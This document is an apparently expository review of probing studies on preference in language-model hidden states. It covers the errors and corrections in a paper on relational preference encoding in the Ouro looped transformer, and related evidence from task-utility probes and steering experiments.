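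For each method, they trained a linear scorer on 800 of the prompts, using between 2 and 512 labelled responses per prompt. They chose the penalty on large weights separately for each method, so neither had to use a setting chosen for the other. Each scorer then ranked all 1,000 responses to each of the remaining 200 prompts, and the researchers compared the reward of its top-ranked response with the highest reward among the 1,000. They repeated this with five random splits of the prompts.

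With 64 or more labelled responses per prompt, training on differences gave significantly lower regret under all three reward models. With 512 responses per prompt, it reduced regret by 9.7% and 13.0% with labels from two Skywork reward models, and by 24.0% with labels from ArmoRM.

These results do not carry over directly to probes on HH-RLHF, which has only two responses per conversation. The experiment used squared error on numerical rewards from models, while Kirin's probes use a logistic loss on people's choices. The theory does not cover logistic losses either, which Lee and colleagues leave for future work.

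They did try a logistic loss on pairs in a smaller experiment, where the scorer guided a search for solutions to competition mathematics problems. With a linear scorer, the search solved 16 of 100 test problems after training on pairs and 15 after value regression. With a small nonlinear network, it solved 13 and 10, respectively. With only one search run per method, these differences are too small to show which training method is better.

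The larger experiment shows that a difference probe can outperform a single-response probe even when nothing about the preferences is relational. Each reward model gave every response a single number, independently of the others, so the preferences were absolute by construction and could not contain a cycle. Training on differences still produced a better linear scorer, by as much as 24%.

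## The 2026 claim of relational encoding and the errors behind it

In April 2026, Kirin published the first version of the paper, titled *Relational preference encoding in looped transformer internal states*. It concluded that preference is "predominantly accessible relationally", meaning that a probe can read it by comparing two responses but can hardly read it from one response alone. Two errors had produced the numbers behind this conclusion. Kirin corrected both in July and kept a weaker form of the claim, then found a third error and dropped the claim in November.

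### What version 1 reported

The experiments used Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a looped transformer with 2.6 billion parameters. Most language models send each token through their layers once, but Ouro sends it through the same 48 layers four times. Kirin recorded the frozen model's hidden states after each pass, which gave every token four "loop states" of 2,048 numbers each.

Version 1 compared four ways of reading preference from these states:

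| Reader | Input | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Both responses | 95.2% |
| Difference probe | One response's state minus the other's | 84.5% |
| Best per-response network | One response | 65% |
| Single-response probe | One response | 21.75% |

The evaluator is a pair reader with about 4.7 million parameters. For each of the four passes, it takes a weighted average of each text's token states and subtracts one average from the other. A small recurrent network processes the four differences in order, and a final network turns the result into a score. A positive score means the first response wins.

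The argument from these numbers to the conclusion has four premises, the third of them unstated:

1. The difference probe predicts preference well, so the hidden states contain the information.
2. The single-response probe reads the same states and does worse than guessing, and even nonlinear networks stop at 65% when they score one response at a time.
3. If each response had a value of its own, readers of single responses would do about as well as readers of differences.
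4. A network that reads both responses reaches 95.2%, so noisy labels cannot explain why the per-response networks stop at 65%.

The third premise fails regardless of the reported accuracies. A linear probe on the difference between two responses is equivalent to scoring each response separately and subtracting the scores, so a genuine 84.5% would have been strong evidence that preference is a property of each response. The comparison with 21.75% was also between different measures, since 84.5% is accuracy on pairs and 21.75% is accuracy on individual responses.

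The 95.2% should also have raised doubts. Kirin cited an estimate that HH-RLHF's annotators disagree 25–30% of the time, and noted that reward models trained end to end usually reach 72–75%. Version 1 suggested that the noise estimate was too pessimistic, or that comparing responses could resolve cases that separate scores could not. A flaw in the test was at least as likely. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) treats any near-perfect probe score as a warning sign. One of its probes, trained on captions, scored 0.996 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.730 after the researchers gave both classes of caption the same formatting.

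### Pairs on both sides of the split

Researchers test a probe on data kept out of its training. Kirin built two rows of data from each pair and randomly assigned rows, rather than whole pairs, to training or testing, so many pairs had one row in each set. This error is a form of leakage, in which information about the test answers gets into the training data.

For the difference probe, one row was the chosen response's state minus the rejected one's, labelled 1. The other was the negative of that difference, labelled 0. Suppose a pair's difference is (2, −1), and this row is in the training set. Training arrives at weights of (1, −0.5), which give the row a score of 2.5, so the probe gets it right. If the test set contains the other row, (−2, 1), its score has to be −2.5, which is also right. In general,

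w·(−Δ) = −(w·Δ)

so a probe that fits one row of a pair automatically gets the other one right. This happens even if the fit has nothing to do with preference.

The probe had 2,048 weights and only 1,000 examples, and a linear probe with more weights than examples can usually fit any training labels, even random ones. If 80% of the rows go into the training set, about 80% of the test rows will have their negative in it. A probe that gets all of those right and guesses on the rest will score about 90%, more than the reported 84.5%, without any information about preference.

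Kirin had cited the difference probe's sign flip, called antisymmetry, as a safeguard. Here it made the leak complete.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a companion paper on the same models, Kirin (2026) deliberately rebuilt the row-level split. The probe scored 83.75% on all three versions of Ouro tested. With only 80 test rows, the figure is rough, but it shows that a bad split can turn a weak signal into a result close to the original 84.5%.

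The same mistake pushed the single-response probe below chance, because 74% of its test responses had their partner in the training set. Partners have opposite labels, but their averaged states are often very similar because they share a conversation.

When both responses in a pair are in the training set, the conversation can't help the probe tell them apart, because it appears once with each label. When only one is there, the probe can use features of the conversation to fit that response's label. Suppose the chosen response is in the training set, and the probe's weights give +2.0 for the conversation and +0.3 for the response, a total of 2.3. The rejected response, in the test set, gets the same +2.0 for the conversation and −0.3 for itself. Its total of 1.7 is above the cut-off of zero, so the probe wrongly labels it "chosen", even though the response's own contribution is negative.

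If the probe was at chance on the 26% of test responses whose partner was not in the training set, its overall accuracy of 21.75% means it labelled only about 12% of the rest correctly.

The probe scored 21.75% and would have scored 78.25% with every answer reversed, so its answers were strongly related to the labels. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that single responses contain no usable preference signal. Version 1 nevertheless called the below-chance score "the pivotal finding" and based the relational interpretation on it.

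*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) reports the same effect with a different kind of pair. Its probe was meant to detect when a text contradicts what a language model learned in training. The data contained each example twice, once with such a conflict and once without. At one layer, the probe's accuracy was 24.4% when the rows were split at random and 56% when they were split by example.

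### A bonus for whichever response came first

The evaluator did not have this problem, because Kirin tested it on HH-RLHF's separate test set of 8,552 pairs. Its error came from the order of the two responses. An earlier pairwise network had learned to output about +13 for every pair. The test always put the preferred response first, so this network scored 100% without distinguishing between the responses.

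Kirin noticed the failure and began swapping the order of training pairs at random, but kept testing with the preferred response first. Kirin later reran the evaluator from version 1. It picked the preferred response 94.9% of the time when that response came first and 19.2% when it came second.

To see what happened, write s(A, B) for the evaluator's score when A comes first and s(B, A) for its score when B does. Each pair of scores has two parts:

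content part = ½[s(A, B) − s(B, A)]

order part = ½[s(A, B) + s(B, A)]

When the responses trade places, the content part changes sign and the order part stays the same, so the score is order plus content with A first and order minus content with B first.

Suppose a person preferred response A to response B, and the evaluator's score is 0.9 with A first and 1.7 with B first. Both scores are positive, so the evaluator picks whichever response comes first. The content part is ½(0.9 − 1.7) = −0.4, which favours B, the wrong response. The order part is ½(0.9 + 1.7) = 1.3, which favours the first position. In version 1's test the preferred response always came first, so the order part outweighed the error in the content part and the pair counted as correct.

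Order-independent accuracy counts a pair as correct only when the content part favours the preferred response. By that measure, the evaluator scores 64.7%, about 30 points less than version 1 reported. Kirin audited the same evaluator for the companion paper and found that the order part was on average 1.5 times as large as the content part. In 75% of pairs, the evaluator picked whichever response came first.

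An evaluator that works on differences can still have an order part. Swapping the responses negates the difference, but the final score may not change sign, because the evaluator's later layers contain nonlinear functions that treat positive and negative inputs differently.

Kirin calls the average order part the order offset. This offset explains a pattern that version 1 had presented as a discovery about training. The table shows the evaluator's results after each epoch, or full pass through the training data. The reported accuracies and the correlations come from version 1, and the other two columns come from version 3.

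| Epoch | Reported accuracy | Order offset | Correlation between the two orders | Order-independent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% | +0.53 | −0.92 | 63.7% |
| 2 | 95.2% | +1.26 | −0.94 | 64.7% |
| 3 | 89.5% | +0.83 | −0.97 | 65.0% |
| 4 | 67.2% | −0.04 | −0.96 | 65.3% |
| 5 | 62.4% | −0.12 | −0.97 | 65.3% |

The reported accuracy rises and falls with the offset, while the order-independent accuracy barely changes. In version 1, Kirin interpreted the second epoch as a peak followed by overfitting and credited the training schedule with preserving that peak.

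Training accuracy after the second epoch was 64%, 31 points below test accuracy. Kirin concluded that random swapping had "deflated" the training figure, but in fact the test figure was inflated. An offset that helps in one order hurts in the other, so it doesn't inflate accuracy this way when both orders are equally common. The evaluator's accuracies in the two orders, 94.9% and 19.2%, average to about 57%, which is its test accuracy in random order.

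A dataset's file format can lead to this error. *SciTrue* (2026) describes a dataset for checking scientific claims, in which the development file lists the supported claim of each pair first. A program that breaks ties in favour of the first claim will score well on that file without reading any evidence, but will lose the advantage on test data in a different order.

### Why the correlation check missed the offset

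Version 1 did include a check for order effects. Kirin scored every test pair in both orders and computed the correlation between the two sets of scores. If only content mattered, the two scores for each pair would be negatives of each other and the correlation would be −1. For the network with the constant output of +13, the correlation was about 0. The evaluator's correlation was −0.94, which looked close to ideal.

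Adding a constant to a set of scores does not change their correlation with another set. Suppose three pairs have content parts of −0.4, 0.2 and 0.9, and an order part of 1.3 each. With the preferred response first, the scores are 0.9, 1.5 and 2.2. With that response second, they are 1.7, 1.1 and 0.4. The correlation between the two sets is exactly −1, but all six scores are positive, so the evaluator picks the first response every time.

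If the content and order parts vary independently from pair to pair, with variances C and O, then

correlation = (O − C) / (O + C)

A correlation of −0.94 means that O is about 3% of C. The order part was therefore nearly constant, but we can't tell from the correlation how large it was, because the formula does not contain the order part's average.

Two other numbers in version 1 did show the offset. The score changed sign for only 25% of the pairs when the responses were swapped, and the two scores for a pair added up to +2.51 on average, twice the order offset. Kirin attributed both to a bias that "does not affect preference discrimination accuracy under consistent argument ordering". That is true only if accuracy is measured with the preferred response always first, which requires already knowing which response is preferred.

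Checking for one of these errors could not have exposed the other. An audit of the data split would have found nothing wrong with the evaluator, because its training and test data were properly separate. The difference probe would have passed any test of order effects despite the leak, because its score reverses exactly when the two responses are swapped.

### The July correction and the missing responses

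Kirin published an erratum as version 2 in July 2026. The new analysis split the data by pair, with 32,000 pairs for training the probes and 8,000 for testing them, and scored the evaluator in both orders.

An earlier attempt used only 800 training pairs and scored 51% on every version of Ouro. As Kirin explains in the companion paper, this result was uninformative. The probe had 8,192 features from the four loop states combined, so with so few pairs it would have scored close to chance whether or not the states contained a signal. Fixing the leak without enlarging the dataset could have led to the opposite mistake of concluding that the states contain no preference information.

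With enough data, the difference probe scored 56.5% instead of 84.5%, and the evaluator 63.9% instead of 95.2%. The single-response probe rose from 21.75% to 54.2%, which is above chance, so Kirin gave up the claim that preference cannot be read from single responses. But the erratum still reported a relational advantage of 2.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.3), and Kirin wrote in the companion paper that the central finding's direction still held, but not its size.

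The 2.3-point advantage was again the difference between a pair accuracy and a per-response accuracy. When both probes ranked the same pairs, the advantage shrank to 1.0 point, with an interval from 0.04 to 1.95. Because both probes are linear, even that difference can only come from how they were trained.

The July numbers also contained an error that neither correction addressed. The probes used only the first 384 tokens of each text because the software cut off the rest. Since the two texts of an HH-RLHF pair differ only at the end, the cut could remove everything that distinguished them.

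This happened to 615 of the 8,000 test pairs, and another 34 had identical texts from the start. In all 649 cases, the model received the same input twice, so the difference between the hidden states was zero, and so was the probe's score. The scoring rule counted only positive scores as correct, so all 649 pairs counted as errors.

On the other 7,351 pairs, the same probe was right 61.5% of the time. With half credit for each tie, as if the probe had guessed, its accuracy over all 8,000 pairs is 60.6%. If a score of zero counted as correct, it would be about 64.6%. The treatment of ties alone can therefore change this probe's accuracy by eight points, more than three times the relational advantage in the erratum.

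Keeping the end of each text hardly changed the single-response probe's per-response accuracy, which went from 54.2% to 54.3%. Identical inputs lower this measure much less because the probe gives both texts the same label, and exactly one label is right since one text is chosen and the other rejected. If Kirin had repeated version 2's comparison with the truncation fixed, the apparent relational advantage would have grown from 2.3 to 6.3 points only because identical inputs affect the two measures differently.

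Truncation affected the evaluator less because its inputs could be longer. In the July audit, the 768-token limit left 125 test pairs identical, and excluding them raises the evaluator's accuracy from 63.9% to 64.6%. Kirin found no record of how inputs to the version 1 probes were shortened, so it is unknown whether truncation affected the original numbers.

### What version 3 withdrew

Version 3, published in November 2026, no longer claims that preference is relational. Kirin now calls the question open because the difference probe has no clear advantage when both linear probes rank the same pairs, and a new test with nonlinear networks was also inconclusive.

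Several other claims from version 1 were also dropped. In July, Kirin had already withdrawn the claim that the evaluator outperforms full reward models. Three more had remained after the erratum, and two of these, the peak at the second epoch and the "deflated" training accuracy, resulted from the order offset.

The third was that the probes could not use length as a shortcut because rejected responses tended to be longer. That observation came from a sample of only 500 pairs, and the larger analysis found that people preferred the longer response 52.9% of the time. Kirin also withdrew a statement that Ouro was the only public looped model with accessible loop states, because Huginn is another.

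An outside reviewer found one more problem in a draft of version 3 before publication. Three of the four probe fits had reached the limit on training steps before converging, so the results depended on how many processor threads the computer used. Kirin reran the fits until they converged, after which the number of threads made no difference.

### Three controls for studies of pairs

The errors in versions 1 and 2 could occur in any study that trains probes on pairs. Version 3 recommends a control for each, and a study can apply them in this order:

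1. Keep the text that differs. If the two texts of a pair differ at the end, shorten long inputs from the beginning. Then count the pairs whose inputs are identical token for token, and give exact ties half credit. This has a cost, because a long conversation loses its opening, which may contain the original request.

2. Split by pair. Assign each pair to training or testing before building any rows from it, then count the pairs that have rows on both sides. The count must be zero. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* recommends making the assignment with a hash, a fixed function of each unit's identifier, because a random shuffle can change when the dataset grows. The training set also has to be large enough for the number of features, or a weak signal will look like none.

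3. Score both orders. Compute the content part of each pair's score, report the order-independent accuracy, and give the average order part alongside it. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark in which a language model compares research proposals, does this for all 1,200 of its pairs and also verifies that the texts really changed places. A difference probe passes this control automatically if it has no constant term. If it has one, that constant is an order offset.

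When the same item appears in several pairs, splitting the data by pair can still put that item in both training and test sets. *TRL-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can match records across two tables, and each record belongs to many candidate pairs. In 11 of its 16 data sources, more than half of the test records from each table had appeared in training or validation pairs. Keeping all pairs that share an item on the same side of the split prevents this overlap.

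HH-RLHF may have a milder version of this problem. Its workers compared responses at every turn of a conversation, so pairs from successive turns can share most of their text. Any effect is probably small, because the shared text does not indicate which response won the later comparison. Splitting the data by conversation would rule it out.

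## What the corrected measurements show

With the errors fixed, Kirin's trained readers rank between 59% and 66% of HH-RLHF pairs correctly. Those given both responses at once do at most slightly better than those that score each response separately.

In version 3, Kirin trained the new readers on 32,000 pairs and tested them on 8,000 others. The language model, Ouro, read the last 384 tokens of each text, and Kirin averaged Ouro's hidden states over those tokens. All results in the table are pair accuracies.

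| Reader | Input | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | Text length or size of the state vector | 51.8–52.9% |
| Single-response probe | One state, last loop | 60.8% |
| Difference probe | One state minus the other, last loop | 61.5% |
| Per-response network | One state | 64.9% |
| Pair reader | Both states | 65.6% |
| Version 1's evaluator | Both responses | 64.7%, on different pairs |

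### The linear probes

On the states from Ouro's last loop, the difference probe is 0.7 points more accurate than the single-response probe, a lead of about 56 of the 8,000 pairs. The 95% bootstrap confidence interval, found by randomly resampling the test pairs many times and recomputing the lead, runs from −0.2 to 1.7 points.

An interval that wide implies that one probe is right and the other wrong on roughly 1,500 pairs. The difference probe is right on about 780 of these and the single-response probe on about 720. If a coin toss decided each pair, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in seven.

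When the probes read all four loops, the difference probe leads by 1.3 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 2.3, so chance is a less likely explanation. But both probes do worse than they did on the last loop alone. The difference probe falls to 60.6% and the single-response probe to about 59.3%, and the lead grows because the single-response probe loses more. The four-loop input includes the last loop's numbers, so a probe could match its earlier accuracy by giving the other loops zero weight. Overfitting is the most likely reason that neither does, since each probe now has 8,192 weights instead of 2,048. Because both probes are linear, the lead reflects how Kirin trained them, whatever its size.

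Both probes do clearly better than the simple rules, so they are not merely picking the longer response. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, also found that length was of little use on this dataset. A classifier given only the lengths of the responses scored 49% on HH-RLHF, compared with 96% on RewardBench 2, another collection of preference pairs. The probes could still rely on shortcuts that the rules don't test, such as stock phrases or formatting.

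### A test with nonlinear networks

Comparing the two views requires readers that can do more than a linear probe. Kirin trained two kinds of small neural network. The per-response network computes a score f from one response's state, and ranks a pair by f(A) − f(B). The pair reader takes both states and computes

g(A, B) = ½[h(A, B) − h(B, A)]

where h is a network with two inputs. As explained earlier, this form rules out any advantage from the order of the responses.

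The pair reader can also compute anything the per-response network can, provided h is large enough. If h ignores its second input and outputs 2f(A), then g(A, B) = ½[2f(A) − 2f(B)] = f(A) − f(B). With ideal training, the pair reader would never do worse, and any lead would measure the benefit of seeing both responses together. In practice it may do worse, because it has to learn which of many functions to use from limited data.

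Both networks received the same inputs. Kirin compressed the states to 512 numbers per response using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the states vary most. Kirin computed these directions from the training pairs alone. The compression discards any preference information in directions with little variation, but that information is missing for both networks.

Kirin chose the networks' settings from a fixed grid, using a validation slice of the data, and used five random seeds. The linear results were already known when Kirin designed this test. But before fitting the first network, Kirin fixed the data, the grid, the seeds, the main comparison and the rule for the verdict, and recorded a hash of the protocol, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. Fixing the main comparison in advance matters with effects this small. In the linear results,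 for example, the interval excludes zero with four loops but not with one, so a researcher who chose the comparison afterwards could report either.

The per-response network ranked 64.9% of pairs correctly, and the pair reader ranked 65.6% correctly. Kirin calls this 0.7-point difference "unresolved", with an interval from 0.0 to 1.4 points. The pair reader was 0.3 points behind in one secondary comparison, and the difference was 0.0 points in the other.

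The per-response network is about 4 points more accurate than the linear single-response probe, while giving a network the rival response as well adds less than one point. So most of the networks' gain over linear probes comes from combining features of a single response nonlinearly. The per-response network also nearly matches the 65% that version 1 reported for its best network of this kind. In version 1, Kirin contrasted that figure with the evaluator's 95.2%, but the corrected pair readers also score about 65%.

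Version 1's evaluator has an order-independent accuracy of 64.7%, with an interval from 63.7% to 65.7%. Subtracting this from the new networks' results would be misleading, because Kirin tested the evaluator on HH-RLHF's separate test set. Even so, the evaluator's extra components, such as its learned weights for each token, have no obvious benefit.

Rerunning the evaluator gives a sense of how small these differences are. Kirin repeated the July audit on a fine-tuned version of Ouro with the same settings, and accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.5%. The score changed sign for 311 pairs, most of which had scores close to zero. Kirin suspects rounding errors that depend on how the computer groups the inputs, but did not test this. The effect should matter less in the main comparison, where the two networks read identical stored states.

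### What "unresolved" means

Kirin counts a lead as useful if it exceeds one percentage point. The interval for the main comparison includes values above and below that threshold, so the pair reader might or might not have a useful advantage. Neither secondary comparison supports an advantage above one point.

The best single estimate is still a small lead for the pair reader, and the lower end of the interval is right at zero, so "unresolved" does not mean "no difference". The secondary comparisons show no lead at all, so the result does not count as weak support for relational preference either. It does make a large advantage for the pair reader unlikely, at least with these networks on this dataset. The top of the interval is 1.4 points, far less than the 30 points between version 1's evaluator and its best per-response network.

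More test pairs could settle whether these networks differ by a point. The width of a confidence interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test pairs. If the true lead is 0.7 points, the interval has to extend less than 0.3 points either side to exclude 1.0, compared with 0.7 now. That would take about (0.7 / 0.3)² × 8,000, or 44,000 test pairs. HH-RLHF has enough, with around 161,000 training pairs, of which Kirin used 40,000. But this would still only compare the networks' accuracy, which on this dataset is only loosely connected to whether preference is relational.

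### One pair per prompt cannot reveal a cycle

Some per-response score can always fit HH-RLHF's labels, because each prompt has only one pair and no comparison can contradict another. Most reward-model training data has the same limitation because, as Sun and colleagues point out, it usually compares each response only once, giving N/2 comparisons for N responses.

If the per-response network makes mistakes that the pair reader avoids, the network may simply be too small, or have too little training data, to find a score that fits.

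For example, suppose that people prefer detailed answers to brief ones, cautious answers to detailed ones, and brief answers to cautious ones. A dataset has three prompts with one pair each:

- a question about tax, where the detailed answer beats the brief one
- a question about medicine, where the cautious answer beats the detailed one
- a question about cooking, where the brief answer beats the cautious one

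A per-response network that detects only style gets at most two of the three labels right, while a pair reader that detects only style can get all three. But a larger per-response network could also use the topic, and fit all three labels by scoring detailed answers highly when they are about tax and brief ones highly when they are about cooking. The data don't show that this larger network is wrong, because nobody compared a cautious answer with a brief one about tax.

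A large and stable lead for the pair reader on held-out pairs from new prompts would be evidence of cyclic preferences, but only if we assume that the same kinds of response compete in the same way across prompts. If the topic has nothing to do with which styles appear together, scores that depend on topic will stop working on new questions, and the pair reader's lead will persist. Kirin's test compares how well two readers of limited size learn from 32,000 pairs, which is not a direct comparison of two ways of storing preference.

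A small lead for the pair reader does not show that cycles are rare. In a three-way cycle, the best per-response score gets one of the three comparisons wrong. If 4% of the test pairs came from such cycles and the pair reader got all of them right, those pairs would give it a lead of about 1.3 points, which is inside Kirin's interval. If the pair reader learned the cycles only partly, a larger share of cyclic pairs could produce the same lead.

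### Noise, shared text and search settings

Noisy labels make any difference between readers look smaller. If a fraction e of the labels are flipped at random, a reader with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

The measured gap between two readers is therefore 1 − 2e times the true gap. If a quarter of the labels were flipped (e = 0.25), a true lead of 2 points would appear as 1 point, and the share of cyclic pairs compatible with Kirin's interval would double to about 8%. These figures are only a guide because disagreement between annotators is not purely random, but noise of this size is plausible for HH-RLHF.

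A pair reader could also gain a small lead unrelated to relational preference, because each averaged state includes the shared conversation. The pair reader can subtract one state from the other in its first step, which removes much of what they share. The per-response network processes the conversation and the response mixed together, and its nonlinear steps can keep the shared part from cancelling when the two scores are subtracted. Repeating the test with the last token's state, or with an average over the response alone, would help show whether this matters.

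Averaging over the last 384 tokens also discards the beginning of long conversations and information about where in the text something occurred. Both kinds of network might improve with richer inputs, though not necessarily by the same amount.

The settings that performed best on the validation data were at the edge of Kirin's grid, so better ones may lie just outside it. A wider search could raise the accuracy of either network, and because the lead is 0.7 points, a modest improvement in one of them would change the result.

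The test also can't show what the language model does when it compares responses, because Ouro never read the two responses together.

### Evidence from other models

All of version 3's results come from Ouro-2.6B and two fine-tuned versions of it, and no replication on another model family appears to have been published. Studies of other models show how much accuracy depends on the model, the layer and the dataset.

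*JudgeBreak* is a benchmark of 95 evaluation settings, including creative writing, summarisation and safety. Probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-32B, a much larger model than Ouro, averaged 78.1% pair accuracy. Choosing the best layer improved accuracy by 8 points on average, more than ten times the lead that Kirin was trying to measure. Kirin read Ouro's states only at the end of each pass through its layers, so intermediate layers may hold preference information that is easier to read. But better layers would not help everywhere. Where annotators disagreed about quality, every method in the benchmark stayed close to chance, reaching at most 57% on two such sets of comparisons.

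*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes on differences between hidden states outperform the models' own written judgments across several model families. This supports the general finding that preference information can be read from hidden states. But the probes are linear and the models were acting as judges, so these results also don't show whether preference is a property of each response or of the comparison.

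The closest evidence on HH-RLHF comes from Mukherjee and Sitaram, who tested 50 open-weight models as judges. Each judge read both responses in one prompt before giving a verdict, so its hidden states could contain the result of a comparison. If comparing the responses made HH-RLHF preferences much easier to detect, probes on these states should do well. On average, the probes ranked only 55.5% or 56.3% of pairs correctly, depending on the type of probe. The judges' verdicts, averaged over both presentation orders, were right 58.2% of the time.

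The same probes did far better on LLMBar's adversarial examples, in which the answer that looks better is worse. They reached 84.6% while the verdicts scored 45.6%, so the poor results on HH-RLHF don't reflect a general failure of the probes. The HH-RLHF results are also lower than the 61% that Kirin's linear probes reached on states computed separately for each response. That comparison doesn't show that computing states separately is better, because Mukherjee and Sitaram averaged over models of very different sizes and designed their probes for small sets of labels. A direct test would run one model on the same HH-RLHF pairs, processing the two responses both separately and together, and train probes of equal size on each set of states.

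## Evidence that one option's state carries its value

Some of the clearest evidence that an option's hidden state carries its value concerns a language model's own choices among tasks, not people's choices among responses. After a model reads one task on its own, a linear probe on its hidden state can predict how well that task will do when the model chooses between it and others. In one model, researchers also changed which of two tasks the model chose by altering the hidden states for those tasks.

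Model choices have two advantages over HH-RLHF for this question. A researcher can ask a model for as many comparisons as needed, so each option can be compared with many others instead of just one. The options are also separate prompts, so comparing them puts them all on one scale. Comparing two responses to the same prompt doesn't, because any amount the prompt adds to both scores cancels out.

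### Reading one task at a time

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They took 6,000 tasks from five public collections, including real ChatGPT requests, competition mathematics problems and harmful requests. In each trial, the model saw two tasks in random order and chose which one to complete.

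They then fitted a utility to each task, a single number that summarises how it does against its rivals. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the same project, gives the formula:

P(A chosen over B) = Φ(μA − μB)

Here μA and μB are the two utilities, and Φ(z) is again the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a slightly different curve. If A's utility is 0.5 higher than B's, the language model should choose A about 69% of the time.

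Next, Gilg and colleagues gave the model each task alone, without mentioning a choice, and recorded one hidden state at the end of the prompt. They trained a linear probe on 4,000 tasks to predict a task's utility from that state. Neither the model nor the probe was given a second task at this stage, so the probe scores each task separately.

They tested the probes on new tasks, whose utilities came from a separate round of choices. In a harder test, they trained the probes on 13 of the 14 topics and tested them on the remaining one. The table shows the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities, where 1 is perfect.

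| Model | Familiar topics | Unseen topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

These correlations aren't directly comparable with the roughly 61% of human preferences that Kirin's linear probes ranked correctly. The earlier report gives both measures for a similar Gemma probe, which had a correlation of 0.86 and predicted 77% of the model's choices. Its preferences were also easier to predict, because tasks that range from writing fiction to bribing officials differ much more than two responses to one request. The labels also came from the same model whose states the probe read, rather than from inconsistent crowdworkers.

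Gilg and colleagues took their method for fitting utilities from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). That study covered 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or the United States adopting a carbon tax. Its models chose between two hypothetical outcomes, whereas the models in Gilg and colleagues' study then did the task they chose.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes on the hidden states for one outcome at a time. Each probe outputs a mean utility μ and a variance σ², and the chance of preferring x to y is

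Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

The probes predicted held-out preferences better in larger models, where they were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted separately to each outcome. The strengths of the predicted preferences can fail the cycle-sum test because outcomes can have different variances. But the probes always predict a preference for the outcome with the higher mean, so the predicted preferences can't form a cycle.

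Researchers had built rankings from single-item states before either study. In *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave a language model one sentence per item, such as "The size of China is" followed by a blank, and recorded the model's hidden state at the blank. They then trained a linear probe to score each item, with no correct order in the training data. The training compares items only after the language model has processed each one. Across six datasets, these probes ranked items better than DeBERTa or GPT-2 did when prompted for the ranking. The probes ranked items by properties such as the size of countries or the stance of product reviews, not by the models' preferences.

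### Value or description

A probe could predict utilities without detecting a representation of value. If Gemma usually picks mathematics problems over requests about bribery, a probe that only detects mathematics will predict many of its choices.

To test this, Gilg and colleagues trained another linear probe on vectors from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a text encoder that represents a text's content and is not used to make the choices. The probes on the two chat models' own states predicted utilities better than this baseline, and the advantage was larger on unseen topics.

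The content of the tasks still accounts for much of the signal. In the earlier report, a probe on the base version of Gemma reached a correlation of 0.63 on unseen topics, compared with 0.82 for the chat version. The base version lacks the chatbot training that shapes the chat version's choices, so its states probably helped mainly by describing the tasks. A small text encoder reached only 0.35. A reader objected that this baseline was too weak, and a follow-up test with Qwen3 embeddings came close to the base model.

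A stronger test keeps the task fixed and changes what the model is supposed to like. Gilg and colleagues wrote ten-sentence biographies for the model to adopt and varied one sentence, so that the character was either fascinated by TED talks on AI or found them painfully dull. In comparisons of the two versions, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. Both versions mention TED talks, so the subject shared by the biography and the task can't by itself explain the result. The probe might still be detecting only that the prompt describes the subject favourably.

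Beyond tasks, the probe also gives true statements higher scores than false ones, by an average of 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found a similar overlap in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They identified the main direction along which the model's states varied as it judged 175 value statements, such as whether abortion should be legal. Scores along this direction correlated at 0.995 with scores along a direction for the truth of simple claims about alphabetical order. Pushing the model's states along the first direction changed its choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana".

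The direction that Gilg and colleagues call the preference vector may therefore represent something like general approval, which also covers true statements and is less specific to preference. It would still count as a per-option value if the model computes approval of one task without seeing another.

### Changing the states for one task

The results so far show that a task's state contains information about its value, but not that the model uses that information. Gilg and colleagues used steering to test whether it does. They put two tasks in one prompt, added the preference vector to the hidden states at one task's tokens, and subtracted it from the states at the other's.

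When the push at layer 23 of Gemma was 6% of the average size of a state, the model chose the favoured task about 99% of the time. With the signs reversed, it chose that task about 1% of the time. A push of the same size in a random direction had no effect. The experiment used 150 pairs of tasks, each in both orders. The researchers chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, partly because larger pushes made the text less coherent, so the exact endpoints are exploratory.

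The effect fits a choice that depends on the difference between two separate values. Suppose two tasks have equal utilities and the push changes a task's utility by 1.2. Raising one task's utility and lowering the other's creates a gap of 2.4, so the chance of choosing the raised task is Φ(2.4), or 0.99. Raising only one task's utility creates a gap of 1.2, and the chance falls to 0.88.

When the researchers steered only one task, Gemma's chance of choosing it changed by about 0.5 between the strongest downward and upward pushes, compared with nearly 1 when they steered both. The simple example predicts a larger change for one task, about 0.77. When both tasks were benign, steering one down made Gemma avoid it completely, but steering one up had little effect. Gilg and colleagues suggest that most ordinary tasks already have values near a ceiling. A ceiling is compatible with per-option values,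 because the function that gives each option its value can level off.

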